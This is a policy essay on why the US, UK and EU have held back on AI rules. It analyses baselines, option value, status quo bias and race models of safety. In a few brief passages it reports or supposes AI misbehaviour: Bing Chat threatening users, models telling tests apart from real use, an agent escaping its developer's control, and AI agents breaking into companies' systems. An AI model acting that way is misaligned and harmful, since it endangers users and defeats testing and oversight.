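President Trump's best-known remark on AI rules concerned only his talks with China. On September 24, the day he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, presented this as a prediction that the summit would produce no guardrails. He had refused domestic rules earlier that month, saying that he was himself a sufficient guardrail.

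Some commentators have reasonably treated the two statements as one position. In a Semafor opinion piece, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) described the White House and its allies as isolated in insisting that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments. She also contrasted the president's stance with Xi's, which casts doubt on the president's claim that China agreed with him.

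On September 25, a day after he expressed his wish to leave things where they were, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI, Reuters reported. Taken literally, his wish was inconsistent with that announcement. Such a channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it imposes no duty on any developer.

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It provides for several layers of control, including internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own.

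The accord's audit promise resembles the Illinois requirement that begins in 2028, but the Illinois audits are compulsory. The accord adds no enforceable safeguards, so a company that signed it and then hired a friendly auditor could not be penalized under it, though the company might still be liable under consumer-protection law if it misled the public.

The government had a stronger option. Wired reported on a plan, since shelved, for an industry regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them, under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI equivalent could have helped enforce the accord's promises without the new federal rulemaking body that the White House had told Congress to avoid.

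Congress has passed no law requiring the incident reports that the Super Intelligence Force demanded in October, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that refused. This demand, too, is closer to officials adding a requirement at their discretion than to writing a rule. The Force's 120-day review should end in early 2027 and might lead to a firmer requirement.

### Was the September refusal a policy?

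The test for deliberate inaction requires a realistic alternative, evidence that officials considered it, and a reason that addresses it. The president's refusal of domestic rules easily meets the first two conditions. He could have backed the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, or signed an order like the one he shelved in May. He knew that people wanted him to do more, because he was responding to their warnings when he dismissed the idea of new rules.

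The reason is weaker, and how weak depends on the rule. His main argument has been that America must not lose its lead. That argument applies to a 90-day government review before release, because a review can delay a product. It hardly applies to a duty to report serious incidents, since a developer can file a report after an incident without delaying any release. He has also described himself as a guardrail, but that doesn't explain why a written rule would be worse, or what would happen under a less attentive president.

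So his refusal of lengthy pre-release review was a policy in the strict sense, with a purpose that others can examine. His refusal of incident reporting and audits was also a decision, but he has not given a reason that applies to it. The summit remark is different because a binding agreement with China may not have been a realistic option that week. The incident channel was a realistic option, and the government took it.

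Of the five types of inaction, this was not the inadvertent type. It wasn't imposed either, because nobody was stopping the president from supporting a bill. Some of it may have been reluctant, since Khan complained that the administration had hired none of the experts it would need to vet models. But the lack of staff is a poor excuse, because the government could have hired experts, and an incident-reporting rule would need fewer of them than a vetting scheme.

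That leaves ideological and calculated inaction, and there is evidence for both. Executive Order 14365 says that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", which is an ideological position. But a government acting only on that belief would not have frozen Anthropic's best models over a disputed flaw. The June interventions fit better with a calculation that discretion is more useful than rules. A general rule would bind officials as well as companies, because it would define in advance when the government may step in. Without one, the administration can act severely against one company while remaining lenient with the industry as a whole. This is an inference from the administration's conduct, since nobody in the White House has given it as the reason, and a muddled process could have produced the same pattern.

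### Congress and the November election

Some members of Congress have been trying to act, so its inaction needs a separate explanation. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

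Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups attacked its preemption provisions (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

The package would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so the sponsors split it up. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), no part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a floor vote in December. This is close to imposed inaction for the sponsors, who want a rule but can't yet get it past their colleagues. Congress as a whole is mostly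 delaying, and its members have never voted on whether to impose safety duties on frontier developers.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 3 election, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues reported. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. They and their allies have signalled that they will examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, among other subjects.

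Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the Democrats will be four short. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. The Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Winning that many isn't hopeless, since a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which Hendrix cited, found that 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the president's refusal will probably stand unless he changes his mind or many in his party vote against him.

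Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Its preemption would also become a "floor", meaning it would displace only weaker state laws.

The June draft gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while Illinois allows 72 hours. If Congress enacted the 15-day deadline and federal law were a ceiling, the Illinois deadline would no longer apply and every developer would have 15 days. If federal law were a floor, the Illinois deadline would still apply, but a state could not allow 30 days. Many comparisons will be harder. For example, a state might set a shorter deadline but define an incident more narrowly, and a court would then have to decide which law is stricter overall or compare them provision by provision.

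The floor also changes the bargain behind the bill. Safety advocates gain because states can still set stricter rules than Congress, but companies lose the single national standard that was their main reason to accept federal duties. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, which would make Republican votes harder to get. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

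States may legislate before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and they won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. As more states pass laws, the industry will want federal preemption more, and the sponsors of a federal bill can ask for more in return.

### Britain and the EU have also waited

Britain has also held back on AI rules, though for different reasons than the United States. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It has not introduced a bill, and its AI policy update of September 7, 2026 listed none. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Britain's inaction is easy to identify because the government itself had described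 legislation as plausible.

The EU has postponed duties it had already enacted. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. If one accepts that explanation, the delay is a case of reluctant inaction. It matters less for frontier developers than headlines suggested, because the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025.

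## How should a choice to keep the status quo be judged?

The European Commission at least gave a reason for its delay that outsiders can examine. Judging the delay also requires estimating the harm that will happen in the meantime and the problems that keeping the original dates would have caused. Judging a government's decision to add no rule likewise requires forecasting its effects and comparing them with those of an alternative.

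### The baseline is a forecast

In regulatory analysis, the baseline is a forecast of what would happen without a new rule, and analysts measure the rule's costs and benefits against it. American agencies build their baselines using Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, first issued in 2003. OMB finished a revised version in November 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

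Under the 2003 circular, an agency's baseline should be its best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed rule, including how the market will evolve, what effects other governments' rules will have and how well companies will comply with them. The agency may assume that the future will resemble the present only if that is a reasonable forecast. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice between them matters, the agency should consider reporting results against more than one.

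For AI, it is rarely reasonable to assume that next year will look like this one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that by late 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If capabilities grow this fast under unchanged rules, the harm will probably change too. A good baseline should predict this change, which in hindsight would be called policy drift.

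Suppose break-ins by AI agents cause $100 million of damage this year, and a proposed rule would prevent half the damage and cost companies $80 million a year. If analysts assume that damage without the rule would stay at $100 million a year, the rule prevents $150 million of damage over three years and costs $240 million, so it fails a cost-benefit test. If they expect damage without the rule to double each year as agents improve, the three-year total is $700 million, and the rule passes because it prevents $350 million of damage for the same $240 million.

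A realistic baseline can also weaken the case for a rule. Better models may help defenders as much as attackers, which would reduce the damage. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so a federal requirement that copied it would add little for developers already covered there.

The baseline should also include what companies do voluntarily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to practices such as risk assessments, so requiring them wouldn't be very burdensome. That's true, but those commitments also reduce the benefit of a requirement. If developers would do the assessments anyway, the main value of a mandate is to stop them from quitting later.

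Under the circular, agencies have to analyse the major rules they propose, but nobody has to analyse a rule that an agency never proposes. A government can therefore leave AI rules unchanged without writing down what it expects to happen.

### When waiting is worth it

Option value is the gain from waiting to learn more before making a decision that is hard to reverse. Under the 2003 circular, an agency can count the lost chance to wait as a cost of acting now if delay would reduce uncertainty and some costs of acting are irreversible. It must also count the harm people suffer during the delay.

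This example uses invented numbers, with costs in millions of dollars. A hazard has a 0.3 probability of being real, and after one year everyone will know whether it is. If it is real, it costs 50 a year without a rule and 10 a year with one. The rule itself costs 8 a year. The government can act now or wait, and the example ends after two years.

If the government acts now, the first year costs 8 for the rule plus 0.3 × 10 for the harm the rule doesn't prevent, or 11 in total. If it waits, the first year costs 0.3 × 50, or 15. The cost in the second year depends on how the government can respond to the news.

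| Choice | Year one | Year two | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, and drop the rule if the hazard isn't real | 11 | 5.4 | 16.4 |
| Act now, with a rule that nobody can drop | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Wait, and add the rule at once if the hazard is real | 15 | 5.4 | 20.4 |
| Wait, and need another year to add the rule | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The 5.4 is the 0.3 chance that the hazard is real, multiplied by 18, the combined yearly loss from the rule and the remaining harm in that case.

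In the first year alone, the rule costs 8 and prevents 12 of expected harm, which favors acting. But if the rule is permanent and a later one could follow at once, waiting costs less because of its option value, 20.4 against 22 for acting now. In the other three combinations, acting now costs less, and much less when the rule is easy to drop and lawmaking is slow.

Two people can agree about the danger and still disagree about the policy. If the rule is permanent and lawmaking is quick, acting now is worthwhile only when the probability of a real hazard is above one in three, but that threshold falls to one in nine if the rule is easy to drop and lawmaking is slow. Reversibility and the speed of lawmaking may matter just as much as the likelihood of the danger, which is the focus of much of the argument about AI rules.

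Slow legislation becomes more harmful as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a real hazard does twice as much harm in the second year, so that the loss that year is 100 without the rule and 20 with it. Acting now with a permanent rule then leads to a total loss of 25, while waiting with a slow legislature leads to a total loss of 45.

In the United States, recent AI rules have been fairly easy to drop. President Biden's order and Colorado's 2024 law were both gone within about two years. Congress, meanwhile, has been slow to act even with a drafted bill in front of it. This combination favours acting now, at least if the numbers are similar to those in the example.

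A federal statute is harder to repeal than an executive order, especially once auditors and compliance departments depend on it for work. The administration can also act quickly without Congress, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic. This speeds up the response to hazards officials have already noticed, but it does little about hazards they would learn of only from reports that no one is required to file.

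### Waiting to adopt and waiting to regulate

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave an early version of the option value argument in 1974. In their example, the step worth delaying was building on wild land, because nobody could undo it. In AI, too, the irreversible step may be something a company does. For example, Bengio and colleagues noted that developers can't recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, after they release it.

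Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this kind of waiting mathematically in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In the model, every sector of an economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

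Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but it learns from time passing without one. Let μ be the believed probability that there will be a disaster, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if there is one. As long as nothing happens, the belief falls at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector adopt the new technology only when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

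The left side is the extra output from switching today. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the current risk of disaster (μλ), the chance that the sector is stuck with the technology (η), and the later losses from being stuck. Those losses include the damage, δ, and depend on the two technologies' growth rates, gₙ and gₒ, and on the discount rate, ρ.

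Acemoglu and Lensman found that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. They also found that when potential damages are large, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly. Faster growth makes a disaster worse. It also puts a bigger share of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. If damages are small compared with the technology's output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

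In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. I wouldn't put much weight on those estimates, since they stress how uncertain the inputs are, but their learning rule is more useful. With the same starting numbers, one year without a disaster lowers the probability only from 20 to about 19 per cent, and even 20 such years leave it at about 8. A government therefore learns very little about slow-moving risks from a year without a catastrophe.

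The planner in the model waits to use the technology while the evidence comes in. That doesn't support adding no rules, which lets companies use the technology at their own pace. Companies bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt the technology too early, and they may start in the most dangerous sectors. A tax on its use could slow them down, but a tax at the same rate everywhere can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also considered banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it looks safer.

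The model assumes that society learns equally fast however little it uses the technology. If people instead discover problems mostly through use, some early adoption is worth the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledged that faster adoption may become optimal if rules or other measures can prevent misuse. Good safeguards could then bring the benefits of AI sooner.

Another economist, Gans, found that in many scenarios, making companies liable after harm works better than restricting them in advance. Liability doesn't require anyone to predict the harm, but it works less well if the harm exceeds what the company can pay or if victims can't trace it to anyone. Bengio and colleagues noted that harm from AI can be difficult to trace and that responsibility is spread among developers, app builders and users.

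### Will the evidence arrive by itself?

The two-year example assumed that everyone would know the truth after a year. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for AI. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities change quickly, while evidence about risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no policy recommendations.

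The difficulty is partly scientific, because tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in the world, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Developers also know things outsiders don't, such as what went wrong during training. Major laws also typically take years to pass, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

Casper and colleagues draw the firmer conclusion from similar facts that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate, depending on the type of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that a lack of evidence may justify delaying a ban but strengthens the case for a reporting duty, since the reports would supply some of the missing evidence.

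California is an example of the difference. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which among other things would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which is mostly process regulation. A person can consistently oppose the first bill and support the second.

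Suppose that in the two-year example nobody learns anything in the first year because no rule requires developers to report. The government then faces the same uncertain choice a year later. If it adds the rule then, the total cost is 26 instead of 20.4, even if the legislature acts instantly. A permanent rule costs 22, so waiting is no longer the better option.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is lopsided. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting warnings.

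Some critics compare calls for more evidence on AI to the tactics the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay. It doesn't show that a particular request for evidence is wrong, because an industry can have selfish motives and still be right that a rule would do nothing.

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. One of the main articles they criticize, by Bommasani and colleagues, argues for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy. That leaves room for duties that commit a government to little. The article also calls for incident reporting, although it doesn't specify what regulators should do about it.

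Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would produce evidence, including registering models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had only one fully in place, a government AI institute. State laws have since added several more, including California's incident reports and the audits that Illinois has scheduled.

I think Casper and colleagues' main argument is right, but they understate the downsides. They call the risk of making a few companies do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is fair for a registration form, but an annual audit costs more and gives outsiders access to sensitive information. Reports can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit. They expect this to make developers more careful, and it may, but it could also lead developers to run fewer tests whose results they would have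 to disclose. Legislators can reduce that problem by specifying which tests developers have to run, though that makes the rule more burdensome.

Another objection is that reporting duties lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers. That is a little too trusting of how governments work, but rejecting reporting duties for this reason would mean keeping the public uninformed because the information might lead people to want a rule.

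### Why leaving things alone can look safer than it is

Even with good forecasts, people may favour inaction for bad reasons. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to lesser harm caused by action. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that people were reluctant to vaccinate a hypothetical child if the vaccine could be fatal, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child. The finding is disputed. In a similar study in 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb found that most participants chose to vaccinate.

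An official with this bias would worry more about a testing rule delaying a useful medicine than about a larger harm the rule would prevent. Officials may also have selfish reasons to avoid new rules, since voters can more easily blame them for a rule they wrote than for one they didn't. After a disaster, though, governments may pass a poor rule to show that they are doing something.

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with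 unreliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the other group's service.

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would make things worse, and that lowering it would too, should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If they have no good explanation, there is reason to suspect the bias. Bostrom and Ord were writing about human enhancement and used intelligence as their example, but they meant the test to apply to other subjects as well.

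California, for example, sets a 15-day deadline for incident reports. Someone who opposes cutting it to three days can be asked whether they would also oppose extending it to 30. If they would, they need a reason to think that legislators got the number about right. One such reason might be that engineers need around two weeks to find out what happened.

The test doesn't reveal status quo bias in people who want fewer rules. The Trump administration has tried to block state AI laws, so it evidently doesn't think the current amount of regulation is ideal. It may be wrong about AI, but status quo bias is a poor explanation for its position. The test is also less useful where the current amount is zero, because nobody can propose less and zero is often a sensible amount. This is the case for federal audits of frontier models, since there are none.

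One good reply from defenders of the status quo is that change itself takes money and effort. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which is better than American units but might not be worth the trouble of switching. Similarly, a developer that has just built a reporting system for California would have to rebuild it for a slightly better federal rule. Bostrom and Ord answer that transition costs are paid once while the benefits last. That answer is less reassuring for AI, because a rule that needs rewriting every two years brings new transition costs each time.

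The other reply is that existing arrangements may contain hidden wisdom. A rule that has survived many disputes may work for reasons nobody can fully state. Bostrom and Ord discuss the biological version of this argument, that evolution has already tuned traits such as the size of the heart. They accept it where the trait still does the same job in the same conditions. By that standard, hidden wisdom is a decent argument for keeping the general principles of liability law, which courts have developed over centuries, but a weak one for keeping a computing threshold that is a few years old, or for having no federal rule about a technology so new that Congress has had little chance to learn from its mistakes.

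Bostrom and Ord added a "double reversal test" to deal with transition costs. In one version for AI, suppose developers become more secretive, and a legislature responds by making them publish their safety tests, which restores what the public used to know. Later, the companies become open again and voluntarily publish other useful material. Would it be good to repeal the duty, so that the public knows only as much as before? If not, there is a case for the duty today. The test is suggestive, but it doesn't remove transition costs altogether, because companies in the example have already paid to set up their reporting systems by the time anyone considers repeal, whereas companies today would still have to.

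### What a decision to wait should specify

A government that waits should say what it is waiting for. "More evidence" is too vague, because there will always be more. A year of California's incident reports is specific, but officials would also have to check that they could use those reports to answer their question. Many break-ins fall below California's reporting threshold, so a year with no reports might mean that agents behaved well or that their misbehaviour didn't have to be reported.

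Policymakers who keep the status quo should also say in advance what would make them act. They might commit, for example, to proposing a reporting rule if AI agents break into the systems of three outside companies within a year. They could also say what result would make them drop the idea. Bommasani and colleagues suggested a similar blueprint of policy responses to different conditions, but Casper and colleagues objected that nobody could tell when such a blueprint was complete, a problem that setting a number and a date would help with.

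The delay between the trigger and a working rule also matters. In the two-year example, a government that waits saves 9.6 if it can add the rule at once instead of a year later. That is a good argument for drafting the bill and hiring the experts now, even for people who hope never to need them. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for building governments' capacity to deal with AI before anyone knows which rules are right. The paper assumes that transformative AI is possible, but a government could justify some of this preparation on much weaker assumptions.

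Officials who leave the rules unchanged should say who would bear the harm in the meantime and whether anyone could undo it. Waiting is easier to defend when the main risk is losses that companies can sue over than when it is a biological weapon.

Finally, the decision needs an expiry date. The EU's delay has one, since the postponed duties have fixed starting dates. President Trump's argument about America's lead could apply for as long as America has a competitor, however much harm AI does. Supporters of a new rule should likewise say what evidence would persuade them to drop it. In the example, a rule that lapses unless legislators renew it has an expected cost closer to 16.4 than to 22.

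## Does a rival's progress count against new guardrails?

President Trump usually justifies adding no federal AI rules by saying that the United States must stay ahead of China. In Ireland on September 13, 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

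A careful defender of leaving AI rules unchanged might argue that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, and that new rules would slow American developers while China would not slow its own. On this view, the world would still get the same dangerous technology, but from a government that Americans have more reason to fear.

House Speaker Mike Johnson holds a milder version of this view. He wants "some guardrails" but says losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. In his view, competition with China limits how heavy the rules can be but still allows light ones.

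In September, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, told the heads of AI companies that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He said they should "stop pretending" they needed permission, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because a voluntary slowdown loses as many months to a rival as a compulsory one. Someone who accepts a voluntary slowdown therefore needs another reason to oppose a compulsory one.

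The rivalry argument has four premises: being first matters a great deal, guardrails slow the leader substantially, China is unwilling to restrain itself, and American restraint brings America no gain that makes up for the lost time.

### How much does the lead matter, and how big is it?

On September 29, President Trump said the AI race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place" (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). History gives this limited support. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the American head start didn't decide the Cold War. AI could be different if a leading system can speed up work on its successor, because a small lead might then grow into a large one.

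*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries racing towards superintelligence. It includes a variable for the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner-takes-all). Without that variable, falling behind a rival would be just as bad in the model as losing control of a superintelligence. President Trump's slogan rests on a similar assumption about the size of the prize and leaves out the chance that the winner loses control.

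He has also said that America is "leading by a lot". Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, in a ranking based on users' votes, fell from about 9 per cent in January 2024 to under 2 per cent in February 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Both figures predate the strongest models of 2026, and neither covers unreleased models. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that new models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.AI had narrowed the gap.

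A small gap makes the worry about delay more serious, because even a short delay could erase the lead. But federal safety rules can't have done much to narrow the gap, because hardly any existed.

Chips probably matter more, because developers need huge numbers of advanced ones to train and run frontier models. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In December 2025, however, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

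Defenders of such sales argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be true, but it means accepting some Chinese progress for the sake of another goal, which is also what supporters of guardrails propose. A government could also pair a safety rule with stricter chip controls to make up for any time lost to the rule.

### What do guardrails cost the leader?

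Frontier safety duties are so new that there are few public figures on their cost, but the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and Illinois laws helps show the scale. If an audit and the staff to handle reports cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.025 per cent for one with $20 billion in revenue.

Time matters more than money in a race, and duties differ greatly in how much time they take. If a developer has a seven-month lead, or about 210 days, a compulsory 90-day review before release would use up 43 per cent of it, and a 30-day review 14 per cent. A duty to report incidents would impose no waiting period, though it would take engineers away from other work.

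Even these percentages overstate the setback from a review. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the current one, so a 30-day review makes each release 30 days late, but the delays don't add up. A review also delays the sale of a model more than it delays knowledge of how to build one, and the military could in principle use the model before the public does.

A rule that slows development itself reduces a lead more, because the loss grows for as long as the rule applies. Suppose the leader is 20 months from some decisive capability at full speed and its rival is 27 months away. The leader still gets there first if a rule lengthens its remaining work by less than 35 per cent. If the leader is 70 months away and the rival 77, that limit falls to 10 per cent. The same seven-month lead therefore leaves room for a smaller safety slowdown when the capability is further away.

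Other guardrails help protect the lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure the trained parameters of unreleased models, which a rival could steal instead of catching up through its own research. Incident reports could also help American companies learn of a flaw before a foreign government exploits it. The claim that the leader gains nothing from restraint is weakest for rules like these.

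### Will China restrain itself?

The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that China had rejected any suggestion of a slowdown. China has also voiced concern that people could use AI against its political system, ideology and critical infrastructure, and it updated its AI safety governance framework on September 14 to reduce that risk. The newspaper added that these safeguards are not meant to hold back Chinese companies, but it quoted no Chinese official on the point. The report is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a serious American offer.

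Refusing to slow down is different from refusing guardrails, and China has binding rules on AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content.

China's AI rules serve censorship at least as much as safety. They exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they do little about an agent that escapes its developer's control during testing. But they put duties on companies before release, and Chinese developers caught up considerably while following them. Those developers might have caught up faster without the rules, but their progress makes it hard to argue that every binding duty will make a country fall behind in AI.

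The premise about China is therefore plausible when it concerns the pace of AI development, but false as a claim about all rules. It is a much stronger argument against an American slowdown than against a reporting duty.

### A race between two teams

A mathematical model can show when rivalry leads to too little safety. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) imagined two teams that must each complete W steps to win a prize, B. A safe team completes one step per round. An unsafe team skips precautions and completes s steps per round, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained.

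The model measures what each team earns per round. Teams also earn a little from sales, and precautions cost a little, but the derivation can leave these amounts out if the prize is large enough that they hardly matter.

Two safe teams finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each earns B/2W per round. An unsafe team racing a safe one finishes after W/s rounds and takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback, so it earns (1 − p)sB/W per round on average, and the safe team earns nothing. Two unsafe teams tie, and each earns (1 − p)sB/2W on average.

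Dividing all of these by B/2W gives a simpler table of what a team earns:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Both teams are better off safe than unsafe if 1 > s(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether they end up safe is another matter. In the model, teams tend to copy whichever approach earns more. Suppose that half of the possible rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe team then earns an average of (1 + 0)/2, and an unsafe one earns [2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)]/2. Safety has the advantage if 1 > 3s(1 − p), or

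p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, competition leads both teams to work unsafely, though both would earn more if both worked safely, so an enforced safety rule helps both. At a risk of 60 per cent, for example, two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn 0.6 each. But a team that turns unsafe while its rival stays safe earns 1.2, so neither can rely on the other to stay safe.

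Within the model, the opponents of rules are right when the risk is below 33 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe teams earn 1.2 each, and a rule that made them safe would reduce that to 1. Above 78 per cent, the teams themselves are in so much danger that they tend to become careful without a rule.

Under the same payoffs, a team that is certain its rival will be safe does best by being safe too if 1 > 2s(1 − p). For s = 1.5, this means a risk above 67 per cent. Between 33 and 67 per cent, each team would gain by cheating on a careful rival, so an agreement needs enforcement. Between 67 and 78 per cent, a promise would be enough if each team trusted the other to keep it.

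The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is an awkward argument against guardrails, because these results suggest that a large prize makes competition more harmful to safety. A person who thinks the prize is enormous therefore has more reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Han and colleagues also studied races in which the prize is so far away that income from sales matters more. With their example values and no monitoring, teams that stay careful as long as their rivals do begin to outperform unsafe teams at a risk of 25 per cent, although everyone would be better off taking risks up to 50 per cent. Between those two levels, a government might want to encourage more risk-taking.

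Small penalties don't help much in a race for a large prize. In the model, an unsafe team may get caught and lose its income for that round, but this changes neither threshold when the prize is much larger than the income. To make a difference, a fine would have to be large compared with the prize, or a regulator would have to be able to stop the unsafe work.

The thresholds also depend on how much precautions slow the work. If unsafe work is only 5 per cent faster, the lower threshold falls from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the upper one falls to 68 per cent. A rule that slows work only slightly can therefore be worthwhile at a much lower risk than one that slows it a lot.

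### What the model leaves out

The model measures earnings per round, so the same prize is worth more if it comes sooner. If a safe race takes twelve years, an unsafe one takes eight, and its prize counts as 50 per cent more valuable. Getting medicines earlier might justify some of that increase, but 50 per cent is a lot. The finding that safety rules can reduce welfare depends on this extra value for speed. If the prize were worth the same whenever it came, two unsafe teams would earn less than two safe ones at any risk above zero. The lower threshold would disappear, and the upper one would be 67 per cent at every speed.

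Harm to outsiders is a bigger omission, since the model defines "welfare" as the racers' average earnings. Han and colleagues did test a version in which a setback also hurts the safe competitor. This change left both thresholds the same in a race for a large prize, because the safe competitor had already lost the prize.

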